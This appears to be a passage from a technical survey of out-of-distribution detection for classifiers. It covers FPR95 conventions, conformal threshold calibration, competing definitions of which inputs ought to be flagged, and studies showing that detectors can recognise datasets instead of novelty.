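OOD detection usually treats in-distribution inputs as positive. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, follows this convention. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant before applying softmax, and slightly alters each image in the direction that raises its top probability, which tends to affect in-distribution images more. Liang and colleagues tested a classifier of small photographs on images from a different dataset, and FPR95 was 34.7% with plain MSP and 4.3% with ODIN.

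A false positive here is a shifted image that the detector accepts as familiar, so the false positive rate is the share of shifted images it misses. With 5% of familiar images flagged, ODIN raised the detection rate for shifted images from 65.3% to 95.7%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses the same convention.

Other papers call the inputs to be flagged positive. Colombo and colleagues do, although their printed formula for the false-positive rate has an inequality the wrong way round. So does *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, even though it cites Liang and colleagues for the measure. Under this convention, a false positive is a familiar input that the detector flags. In terms of the detection rate $D$ and the false-flag rate $F$,

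$$\text{FPR95} = \begin{cases} 1 - D \ \text{ when } F = 5\%, & \text{if in-distribution inputs are positive} \\ F \ \text{ when } D = 95\%, & \text{if inputs to be flagged are positive} \end{cases}$$

Lower is better under both conventions, and an uninformative detector gets about 95% under both, so it is hard to tell from the numbers which one a paper uses. But the choice can reverse a comparison. Detector A has an FPR95 of 10% under the first convention and 100% under the second, and detector B has these values swapped.

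Bhaskhar and colleagues report FPR80 for TRUST-LAPSE without saying which inputs are positive, but they write that a high value means "most predictions are not being trusted" and will lead to algorithm aversion. That description fits only the second convention, in which FPR80 is the false-flag rate at an 80% detection rate. Under the first, a high value would mean the system trusted too many bad predictions.

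Their AUPR figures support the same conclusion. When they tested a photograph classifier on familiar images plus one new class, pickup trucks, MSP had an AUROC of 79.4% but an AUPR of only 29.2%. An AUPR that low implies that the positives were a small minority, which here means the pickup trucks.

The code would settle the question, but Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2023) wrote on the *TrustLapse* repository page in April 2023 that they were still cleaning it up for release, and that anyone who wanted it sooner could email them. The second convention is very likely but unconfirmed.

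### Setting a threshold from familiar data

A high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists but doesn't identify it. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it also doesn't measure how far apart the two groups are. Bhaskhar and colleagues noticed that, despite high AUROCs, their basic score and all the baselines left only small margins between trustworthy and untrustworthy inputs, which made the results sensitive to the exact threshold.

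The simplest way to choose a threshold needs no shifted examples. The operator collects familiar inputs that the model didn't see in training, computes their mistrust scores and sets the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile. About 5% of future familiar inputs should then score above it.

Conformal calibration replaces "about 5%" with a guarantee of at most 5%. Suppose there are 999 calibration scores, and the system flags a new input if its score is above the 950th smallest. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 inputs is equally probable, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. The system flags it only if its score ranks from 951 to 1,000, which has a probability of 50/1,000, or 5%. Ties can only lower this probability.

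In general, for $n$ calibration scores and a target false-flag rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad P(\text{flag}) \le \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The proof makes no assumption about the distribution of the scores or the model's quality. The guarantee covers only false flags, so it holds for a useless score as well as an excellent one.

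The guarantee also holds only on average. With a target of 5%, 19 calibration scores are enough, and the threshold is the largest of them. But there is a 14% chance ($0.9^{19}$) that all 19 come from the lowest 90% of sound scores, in which case the true false-flag rate will exceed 10%. With 999 calibration scores, the true rate will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%.

The average can also hide differences between groups of users. Suppose a tenth of speakers have an accent that is rare in the training data. A false-flag rate of 32% for them and 2% for everyone else gives 5% overall, which satisfies the guarantee.

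Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. It holds if the calibration and new inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Calibrating on training inputs breaks it, because the model has already been fitted to them. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that detectors calibrated on training data had 1.94 times the intended false-flag rate, so a 5% target would become almost 10%. The embeddings of training and test inputs differed in their spread along each dimension, and correcting for a difference in their averages didn't help.

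Held-out calibration data avoid that problem, but the inputs can still change after deployment. The same study found that updating the detector during use to adapt to such changes can make detection worse. One way to update it is to store the inputs that look most unfamiliar and compare new ones with them. If the detector stores familiar inputs by mistake, it becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. When shifted inputs were rare and came in bursts, AUROC fell 0.163 below that of the same detector without updates, and the false-flag rate no longer matched its target.

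### Why the detection rate has no such guarantee

The calibration argument needs only a sample of sound inputs. A similar argument for the detection rate would need a representative sample of the bad inputs the system will receive, and nobody has such a sample for unfamiliar inputs.

*TSRE* (2025) describes OOD detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that an input comes from the training distribution, and flagging the input rejects it. We can fix the rate of false rejections in advance because the null hypothesis specifies the distribution of the data. The chance of a correct rejection depends on the alternative, so we can't calculate it when the alternative is "any other distribution".

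No method that trusts some inputs can guarantee a positive detection rate for every possible shift. For any threshold, a shift could consist entirely of bad inputs that score below it, and the detection rate on that shift would be zero. The dogs whose embeddings overlapped with those of cats come close to this. A detection rate of 95% on unfamiliar words is good evidence of how the detector will respond to similar words, but not to music or a faulty microphone.

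Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, worked out what this means for safety engineering, using the example of software that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. The probability of missing a sign without any warning has to stay below 0.2%. They suppose the software operates outside its intended scope 0.05% of the time, for instance because the car has crossed into France, and assume it always fails there. Testing can't justify a more optimistic assumption, because no dataset represents every condition outside the intended scope.

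An out-of-scope detector could reduce that risk, but Kläs and colleagues don't think engineers can say by how much. Engineers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate and compare the detector with others on chosen datasets, but these results give "no absolute numbers" for out-of-scope detection. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence but leaving them out of the calculation that shows the system meets its target.

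They make an exception when engineers know what the shift will be. If half of out-of-scope cases involve driving abroad and a satellite position check catches 99% of those cases, the check catches at least 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases. The calculation can include that figure because the check targets one known cause, whose frequency engineers can estimate.

The asymmetry also doesn't apply to mistakes on familiar inputs. A held-out test set contains a representative sample of these mistakes, so we can estimate both rates from it. In another part of the stop-sign example, a monitor detects 85 of about 200 failures in a test set. Kläs and colleagues conclude with 99.99% confidence that it detects at least 30% of such failures.

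The bound on false flags covers only inputs like those in the calibration set. Even if the recogniser still identifies digits correctly through the hissing microphone, the system could flag them all without violating the 5% guarantee.

### Tuning on errors or shifted examples

The quantile method doesn't use the detection rate, so its threshold may be far from the best one. Many researchers instead tune their detectors on some shifted examples. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset, chose the ODIN settings that minimised FPR95 on them, and tested on the remaining images. They reported that the choice of tuning dataset seemed not to matter. Even so, a developer who has examples of a shift can prepare for it in ways that aren't possible when the shift is unexpected.

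DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed setting the threshold with familiar inputs that the model gets wrong instead of real shifted ones. They chose the threshold that best separated the classifier's errors from its correct predictions on held-out images, then used it to detect images from other datasets. Compared with tuning on real shifted images, this raised the detection error (the average of the miss rate and the false-flag rate) by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points across three networks and two scores. The largest increase was from 10.9% to 12.7%.

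The substitute thresholds flagged more inputs than the thresholds that best detected the other datasets, presumably because a network's errors on familiar images look less unusual than images of something else. Flagging more inputs helps if missing a bad input is worse than flagging a good one. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) uses a similar method for a model that predicts arc weld quality, choosing the threshold that best separates the model's correct predictions from its errors on validation data.

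Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, compared ways of choosing a threshold on a much larger scale. They built 24 monitors by combining three image datasets, two networks for each dataset and four scores, including MSP and Mahalanobis distance. They tested each monitor against nine threats: three datasets of unfamiliar classes, three changes to the image (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three kinds of adversarial attack. An input counted as bad if the classifier got it wrong, whatever its source.

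For each monitor and threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets of images:

- familiar images only
- familiar images plus the threat that the monitor would later face
- familiar images plus the eight other threats
- familiar images plus all nine threats

They then tested every threshold on new images of the familiar kind, mixed with examples of the target threat. This design shows what happens when the threat is unexpected and whether tuning on other threats helps.

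They first chose thresholds to maximise F1. Because of the weakness of F1 described earlier, the resulting threshold flagged every input in the test set in 116 of 864 runs. One remedy they tried was to repeat examples from the smaller group until the tuning set was roughly balanced. The other was to maximise the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of sound inputs left unflagged, $\sqrt{D(1-F)}$, which is zero for a detector that flags everything or nothing.

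Knowing the threat in advance gave the best results. Surprisingly, tuning on the other eight threats didn't make up for not knowing it. The best strategy without advance knowledge was to tune on familiar images alone and maximise the geometric mean. It scored significantly higher on the geometric mean than the best strategy that used the other threats, and about the same on F1. Adding the target threat to a tuning set that already contained the other eight made no significant difference.

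Dang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on one of their cases. The other threats were so varied that they spread out the scores of both correct and incorrect predictions. The classifier still got some heavily altered, very unusual-looking images right, while some almost imperceptible attacks caused errors. Maximising the geometric mean then set the threshold too high, and maximising F1 set it too low.

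They also tested the conventional rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions. It raised fewer false flags than maximising the geometric mean, but it caught fewer errors and had worse F1 and geometric-mean scores. An operator who can check only a few flags may still prefer it. The choice depends on how the operator weighs missed errors against false flags, though the 95% figure is often used out of habit.

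The study's statistical tests rank the strategies by how consistently one beats another, so they don't show how large the differences are. All the classifiers worked on small images. A narrower set of practice threats, closer to the expected one, might also help more than the random mixture did. Still, the results are a reason to be sceptical of published detection rates when the developers tuned on the same kind of shift they tested on.

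More recent work has tried to tune detectors without any shifted examples. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, object that developers often choose a tuning dataset ad hoc, and that it may not resemble the unknown inputs a system will receive. Their method uses only the network's training data. It consistently beat simpler ways of tuning without shifted examples when the detector had many adjustable parameters, and roughly matched them when it had few.

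## Which inputs ought to be flagged

To compute a detection rate, a tester has to label every test input as bad or sound. Researchers have used three definitions of a bad input, and the same detector can look excellent under one and poor under another.

Under the distribution-based definition, an input is bad if it comes from any distribution other than the training distribution. Under the class-based definition, it is bad only if its correct label is not among the trained classes. Under the model-based definition, it is bad if the deployed model gets it wrong, wherever it came from. The table applies all three definitions to recordings that the digit recogniser might receive.

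| Recording | Recogniser's output | Distribution-based | Class-based | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "seven", usual microphone | "seven" | sound | sound | sound |
| mumbled "nine", usual microphone | "five" | sound | sound | bad |
| "seven", hissing microphone | "seven" | bad | sound | sound |
| "seven", hissing microphone | "one" | bad | sound | bad |
| "left", usual microphone | "five" | bad | bad | bad |

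The definitions agree only on the top and bottom rows. Most research on OOD detection defines the task by whether an input comes from the training distribution, but tests detectors on new classes. In these tests, the definitions differ only on familiar inputs that the model gets wrong.

### Model scope and the perfect monitor

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue for the model-based definition. Let $f(x)$ be the model's prediction for an input $x$, let $\Omega(x)$ be the right answer, and let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all possible inputs. The model's scope is the set of inputs that it gets right:

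$$D_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

The perfect monitor flags every input outside the scope and none inside it:

$$m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in D_f \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An input outside $D_f$ is out-of-model-scope. The perfect OOD detector has the same form, with the set of in-distribution inputs, $D_{\text{ID}}$, in place of $D_f$.

Two networks trained on the same images have the same perfect OOD detector, because $D_{\text{ID}}$ depends only on the training data. But the networks make different mistakes, so a perfect monitor for one would not be perfect for the other. Retraining a model can therefore change which inputs its monitor ought to flag.

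Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a proxy for error detection. Engineers monitor a model to stop its errors, and they look for unfamiliar inputs because they expect the model to make errors on them. A proxy makes sense when the real target is hard to measure, but test sets are labeled, so a tester can check directly which predictions are wrong.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, define almost the same task and call it model-specific detection. In their definition, the correct label $y$ may be one of the trained classes or a new one. Inputs from new classes, such as "left", are always bad because $f(x) \neq y$ whatever the model outputs.

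They also show that two common ways of treating covariate shift are special cases of their definition. Some researchers want a detector to flag every covariate-shifted input, which would be correct if the model got all of them wrong and all familiar inputs right. Others want it to accept all of them, which would be correct if the model made no mistakes on either kind of input. The accuracy of real models falls between these two cases.

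### Where a shift begins

Guérin and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, on brightened versions of the test images. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the unaltered test images, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Because accuracy falls gradually, these figures don't show at what point the images become "shifted".

Wherever a tester draws the line, a perfect OOD detector will make mistakes as a monitor of this network. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of unaltered and brightened images, and the detector flags exactly the brightened ones. At a factor of 2, the network gets 19.6% of the brightened images and 6.3% of the unaltered ones wrong, so the detector catches $19.6/(19.6 + 6.3)$, or 76%, of the errors. It also flags $80.4/(80.4 + 93.7)$, or 46%, of the correct predictions. The same calculation gives the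 other rows of the table.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 46% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 37% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 29% | 0.62 |

Under the distribution-based definition, this detector would have an index of 1 in every row.

Human judgment doesn't settle which inputs should be flagged. Guérin and colleagues discuss a benchmark in which two annotators had to agree that an image was out-of-distribution, and object that images that are difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for a network. The boundary is clearer for new classes, since a dinosaur plainly doesn't belong to any class in CIFAR-10. But extreme brightening can make even class membership unclear, because it is debatable whether an almost white picture of a dog should still be labeled "dog".

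A less arbitrary definition would use an accuracy floor, so that a set of images is out-of-distribution for a model if the model's accuracy on it falls below, say, 70%. Guérin and colleagues consider this definition unambiguous once someone has chosen the floor, but point out that it describes sets rather than individual images. A set of images at a brightness factor of 3 would count as out-of-distribution, because accuracy on it is 55.2%. If an equal number of unaltered images were added, accuracy would rise to 74.5%, and the same brightened images would count as in-distribution.

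The same difficulty affects Bhaskhar and colleagues' first requirement, that mistrust be high under a large distribution shift. Whether a model "generalises" to a new microphone depends on its accuracy over many recordings. But a mistrust score applies to one recording at a time, and the recogniser may get that recording right even if it fails on most of the others. An accuracy floor suits a different task, detecting a drop in a deployed model's performance over a period.

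### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues tested on a larger scale how well the distribution-based definition works as a proxy. They paired each of three familiar image datasets with nine shifted ones, three each for new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks, the same kinds of threat that Dang and colleagues later used. They used two network designs for each of the 27 combinations, which gave 54 scenarios.

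The researchers knew which dataset each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. In the 18 new-class scenarios, it caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. It did even worse on altered images and adversarial attacks. It flagged no correct predictions on new classes, because every prediction there is wrong, but it rejected many correct predictions on the other shifts.

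All the errors it missed were mistakes on familiar images, so the 93% depends heavily on the mixture of inputs. For the network with 93.7% accuracy on familiar images, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors if the test has one new-class image for every familiar one, but only 61% if there are ten familiar images for every new-class one, as is more likely in use. The detector is perfect in both cases, so neither percentage measures its quality.

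A proxy that is too optimistic can still be useful for choosing between real monitors. To check this, Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in all 54 scenarios. Three were Mahalanobis distance, MSP and the energy score, which is computed from all the logits. Two more added ReAct, which clips unusually large values in the embedding, to MSP and to the energy score. The sixth, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the embeddings of the training images and flags any input outside them.

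The monitors ranked differently under the two definitions. Outside-the-Box was clearly the best at catching the models' errors but did not stand out at catching images from other datasets. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see when monitors were judged on catching errors. Every monitor except Outside-the-Box, which needs no threshold, used the threshold that maximised its F1 score, so some of the differences may come from the weaknesses of F1. The comparison also shows which monitors won consistently, but not by how much.

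The model-based definition also suggests fitting a monitor only to the training images that the model classifies correctly. Developers usually fit it to all of them. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these had outlying embeddings, which make a box that has to contain them much larger. When misclassified images were left out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%. The share of its flags that were right stayed at about 68%.

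### How a better model changes the answer

Averly and Chao first asked what would happen if a detector tried to flag every covariate-shifted image. Their familiar data was ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used four shifted datasets: ImageNetV2, a newer collection gathered in a similar way; sketches; renditions in other artistic styles; and ImageNet-A, photographs that an earlier classifier had confidently misclassified. They tested two classifiers, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a version of CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text and handles changes of style better. The detector was MSP, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images.

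| Shifted images | ResNet-50: right | ResNet-50: accepted | CLIP: right | CLIP: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| Renditions | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

CLIP classified renditions correctly far more often than ResNet-50 did. MSP flagged 28.4% of the renditions with ResNet-50 but only 7.7% with CLIP. A larger CLIP model classified 87.7% of them correctly, and MSP flagged only 3.9%. A tester using the distribution-based definition, which counts every rendition as bad, would conclude that monitoring became much worse as the model improved.

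The table also shows real failures. With the smaller CLIP model, MSP accepted 92.3% of the renditions, but the model classified only 60.6% correctly, so at least 31.7% were both misclassified and accepted. ResNet-50 misclassified every ImageNet-A photograph, and MSP still accepted 81.5% of them. These accepted errors are misses under the model-based definition too, although ImageNet-A is an unusually severe test.

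In their main experiments, Averly and Chao added eight datasets of new classes and compared five detectors on several networks. They separately measured how well each detector caught mistakes on familiar images, mistakes on covariate-shifted images, and new classes. MSP was the best at catching mistakes on familiar images, and generally the best at telling right from wrong predictions on covariate-shifted ones. For new classes, no detector was best overall. MSP tended to do worse than newer methods when the classifier was very accurate, but it was the best choice for one of the CLIP models.

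Separate figures are more useful here than a single pooled detection rate, which would depend on how many new-class images the tester included. Changing that number could change which detector ranked first.

More accurate classifiers generally made bad inputs easier to detect, but not always. A ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe was more accurate than many other networks, yet its errors were harder to detect. Averly and Chao suspect that some techniques in the recipe make networks more overconfident.

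They also set the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images that the classifier gets right, rather than the usual 95% of all familiar images. Misclassified images tend to have low confidence, so leaving them out allows a stricter threshold. With ResNet-50, all five detectors then flagged more new-class images, and MSP improved the most.

### Lucky guesses on ruined inputs

Suppose a recording of "seven" is so noisy that nobody could identify the word, and the recogniser happens to output "seven". Because the prediction is right, the recording is within the model's scope and the perfect monitor would leave it unflagged. That seems wrong, because nobody should rely on the prediction. No real monitor could follow the rule anyway, since nothing in the recording shows whether the guess was correct.

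The problem is worse when there are few classes. A test of a two-class medical model might include 9,000 clear scans, all of which the model classifies correctly, and 1,000 ruined ones, of which it classifies half correctly. An ideal monitor would flag exactly the ruined scans. Under the model-based definition, however, half of those flags would be false, for a false-flag rate of 500 out of 9,500, or 5.3%.

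Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, make a related objection to the view that models ought to generalise to every covariate shift. Some shifts hide or remove the visual evidence a doctor would need for a decision, even though the possible diagnoses stay the same. Anthony and colleagues hold that a monitor should flag such images even if the model is confident and happens to be right. They describe these images as outside the model's scope and cite Guérin and colleagues for the idea. Under the formal definition above, however, a correct guess is inside the scope.

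Replacing correctness with the chance of an error removes most of the conflict. Let

$$r(x) = P\big(Y \neq f(x) \mid X = x\big)$$

be the probability that the prediction is wrong given everything visible in the input. For a ruined scan with two equally likely diagnoses, $r(x)$ is 0.5 whether or not the guess turns out to be right. With the costs $c_m$ for a miss and $c_f$ for a false flag from the earlier cost formula, flagging is worthwhile when

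$$r(x) > \frac{c_f}{c_m + c_f}$$

If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false flag, the system should flag any input with more than about a 0.2% chance of error. It would flag every ruined scan and leave a clear scan unflagged if the model was almost certain to be right.

Testers can't observe $r(x)$, because each test image usually has one label and the model is either right or wrong about it. They can still evaluate scores against actual errors, because on average no score achieves a higher AUROC against those errors than $r(x)$ itself. Lucky guesses on ruined inputs lower the best attainable AUROC, so a figure below 100% may be partly due to those inputs rather than a poor score. Comparisons between detectors on the same images are still meaningful.

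There is still disagreement about whether to flag shifted inputs that contain enough information for a correct prediction. In one experiment, Anthony and colleagues counted every skin photograph with ink on it as an input to flag. Purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. These are large drops for a medical system, but the classifier probably still got most of the marked photographs right. Flagging all of them makes sense if the model's developers never tested it on ink and a miss could be very harmful. It is harder to justify if ink is common and the lesion is plainly visible.

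### The invisible gorilla effect

The main finding of Anthony and colleagues is that detectors tended to be better at flagging an unfamiliar object if its colour or brightness resembled the part of the image that the classifier relied on. The effect is named after a psychology experiment with a loosely similar result, in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts and many failed to see someone in a black gorilla suit walk through the scene.

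Skin lesions are reddish, and Mahalanobis distance separated lesion images with red ink from familiar ones with an AUROC of 77.0%, compared with 63.6% for green, purple and black ink. Most of the 40 detection methods tested on seven benchmarks showed a similar drop. On the skin images, methods that use a network's internal features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points when the ink's colour was unlike the lesion's, while methods that use the network's output or last hidden layer lost 1.5.

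An experiment on chest X-rays provides the best evidence that the classifier's task causes the effect. The classifiers looked for enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and Mahalanobis distance was better at detecting small bright squares than small dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, the dark squares became easier to detect.

The formula for Mahalanobis distance may explain this. It gives little weight to directions in which familiar embeddings already vary a lot. Differences in ink colour tended to lie along those directions, so even a striking colour added little to the score. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods, but not all.

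The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Only 22 images had red ink alone. Colour charts, the patches that photographers place beside a lesion, gave much larger samples, but the gap for Mahalanobis distance was only 1.3 points there. The researchers also chose the best settings separately for each type of object, which a developer can't do without knowing which objects will appear.

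These results matter however a bad input is defined. Purple ink lowered accuracy and was relatively hard to detect, and across ink colours the drop in accuracy was only weakly correlated with detectability. A high detection rate for an artefact in one colour may therefore not hold even for the same artefact in another colour.

### What a classifier's features can reveal

Li and colleagues make the opposite criticism of OOD detection. They accept the goal of identifying inputs from a different distribution, but argue that scores taken from a classifier can't do this. A distance score measures how unusual the embedding is, and a confidence score measures how uncertain the model is about which trained class to choose, so both can miss an unfamiliar input that has an ordinary embedding and a confident prediction.

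The dogs whose embeddings overlapped with those of cats are an example. The network classified its three training classes with about 95% accuracy, but Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

To test whether larger networks have the same problem, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled embeddings of ImageNet images and unfamiliar images, then tested whether it could separate new examples. Real detectors never get such labels, so the researchers reason that if the oracle can't separate the two groups, no detector that uses those embeddings can. They call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 irreducible error. On a difficult set of new classes, this error was still above 5% for the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data.

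"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate embeddings that a linear one can't. But the oracle has a large advantage over any real detector, and the detectors did worse than it did. One reason is that only a few directions in the embedding help detect any given kind of unfamiliar image. When the researchers used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped on one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

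Confidence scores have a different weakness with images that fit more than one label, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show several objects. Networks are less certain about these photographs, and when Li and colleagues compared only them with unfamiliar ones, AUROC was about 0.6. Confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 networks.

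Flagging inputs that have low density under a model of the training data can work worse when the model is correct than when it is wrong, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct density model for familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A model with its mean far below zero fits the familiar data very poorly, but it gives higher mistrust to larger values, which is the best possible rule here. Its AUROC approaches 92.1% as its mean moves further below zero. The best rule depends on how probable an input is under one distribution relative to the other, and the density of familiar data doesn't determine that ratio.

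How much this undermines the first requirement depends on the definition of a bad input. For covariate shift, a score that measures the model's uncertainty about the label may be more useful than one that measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. In one of their language experiments, Li and colleagues used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, confidence scores accepted more than 95% of pairs from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI has the same three labels as the training data, so the model may well have got many of those pairs right. Accepting the pairs it got right is a failure only if a bad input is defined as one from a different distribution.

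All three definitions count the dogs as bad, because they come from another distribution, their class is new, and the model gets every one of them wrong. Changing the definition therefore can't help a score that barely separates them from cats. A classifier-based score may meet the first requirement for new classes on particular test sets, but it can't be expected to do so in general.

Attempts to fix this can make the model worse. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain about a chosen set of outside images. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, it improved detection of most new-class datasets, but accuracy on covariate-shifted images fell by more than 10%. Adding an explicit "something else" class worked only for things similar to that class's training examples. A network that learnt keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "something else", recognised bottles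 and cans as outsiders but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

### Model scope in aircraft landing

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of model scope to landing aircraft with cameras, where a network draws a box around the runway in each image. The application shows how much judgement it can take to decide whether a prediction is wrong. The researchers use Guérin and colleagues' definition of model scope but call it "purely theoretical", because applying it to every possible image would require the right answer for every image.

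A predicted box almost never matches the true one exactly, so it counts as correct if the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.7. Many other applications require only 0.5, so the same prediction with a score of 0.6 would be an error for this landing system but correct in those applications. An image also counts as wrong if the network misses a runway or finds one that isn't there.

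Dario and colleagues combine model scope with other checks. Their system first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits its designers intended. It then compares simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with the training data. The network processes the image only after these checks, and a third monitor looks for signs of an error in the network's internal values. The system rejects an image from outside the intended limits even if the network would have found the runway. Being outside those limits is a fourth reason to flag an input, and it doesn't depend on the model's accuracy or the training data.

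Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use the term "out-of-model-scope" differently from Guérin and colleagues. Their network estimates the positions of the runway's corners, and an input is out-of-model-scope if the network's internal representation lacks the runway features on which its estimates normally depend. An input without those features would be outside the scope even if the estimate were accurate by luck, whereas Guérin and colleagues would count it as within scope. This definition avoids relying on an error tolerance. The median error was 1.9 pixels, and errors above two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres, so a small change in the tolerance could move many images from sound to bad.

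To apply their definition, they broke the network's embeddings into 512 recurring components and trained a simple classifier on which of them were active. Using only 34 components, the classifier separated image crops that contained the runway from crops that left out all four of its corners, with an AUROC of 0.96. The task is impossible without the corners in view, so the crops that left them out resemble the ruined recordings above. The test did not measure whether the monitor flags bad estimates when the runway is clearly visible.

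## Which inputs ought to stay trusted

A false-flag rate depends on which inputs the tester puts on the trusted side. Most testers use the held-out split of the training dataset, which is the easiest possible trusted set. It comes from the same collection as the training data, so it shares the same cameras or microphones, resolution, file compression and preferences of whoever chose what to include. The inputs to flag usually come from another collection, which differs in all these ways as well as in its classes.

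A detector can do well on such a test by recognising which collection a recording came from. Suppose all the spoken digits have a faint electrical hum in the background, and the unfamiliar words, taken from another collection, do not. A rule that flags every recording without the hum has a detection rate of 100% and a false-flag rate of 0%, although it ignores the word spoken. In use, it would flag every digit spoken into a better microphone and accept an unfamiliar word such as "left" whenever the hum was present. Measuring both rates exposes detectors that give every input the same answer, but it does not expose this rule, because its answer varies with the input, even though it depends on the hum instead of the word.

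Adding digits from other microphones to the trusted side would reveal the rule's flaw. If these digits make up a share $c$ of the trusted recordings, the false-flag rate rises from 0 to $c$. They also get the same score as the unfamiliar words, so AUROC falls from 1 to $1 - c/2$, or 0.75 if half the trusted recordings come from other microphones.

### Evidence that detectors recognise datasets

Real detectors can use the same shortcut, which Bhaskhar and colleagues also tested for by relabelling spoken digits. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed how well it can work with a classifier of handwritten digits. They built a score from the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which mostly reflect an image's style, such as its contrast and texture, rather than what it shows. The score separated the held-out digits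 from pictures of letters and clothing with an AUROC of 99.8%, compared with 96.1% for MSP. On textures, objects and scenes it reached almost 100%.

Some popular test images are even easier to recognise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark for about 40 detection methods, leaves out two sets of resized images that Liang and colleagues had used. Obvious artefacts made these images trivial to detect.

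A detector can also use the shortcut by learning to recognise the unfamiliar dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a linear rule to the embeddings of familiar images and half the images from one unfamiliar dataset, then tested it on the other half. They compared this with fitting the rule to several other unfamiliar datasets and testing it on one left out of the fitting.

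| Familiar data | No fitting | Fitted to the same unfamiliar dataset | Fitted to other unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.1% | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

The first column shows the AUROC of a distance-based score with nothing to tune. On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain from fitting disappeared when the unfamiliar dataset was one not used for fitting. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fitting made detection worse. Testing on new images from the dataset used for fitting rules out memorisation of individual images, but the fitted score may still have learnt what that dataset looks like.

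Lee and Kang traced much of the problem to detectors having information about which trained class an image lies near. If the unfamiliar images are all plants, for instance, a detector could learn to flag anything close to the class "daisy", which would fail on unfamiliar images of other things. Sorting the distances to the classes from smallest to largest hides this information, and doing so reduced the inflation. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset, as many researchers do, caused no inflation.

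### Full-spectrum detection

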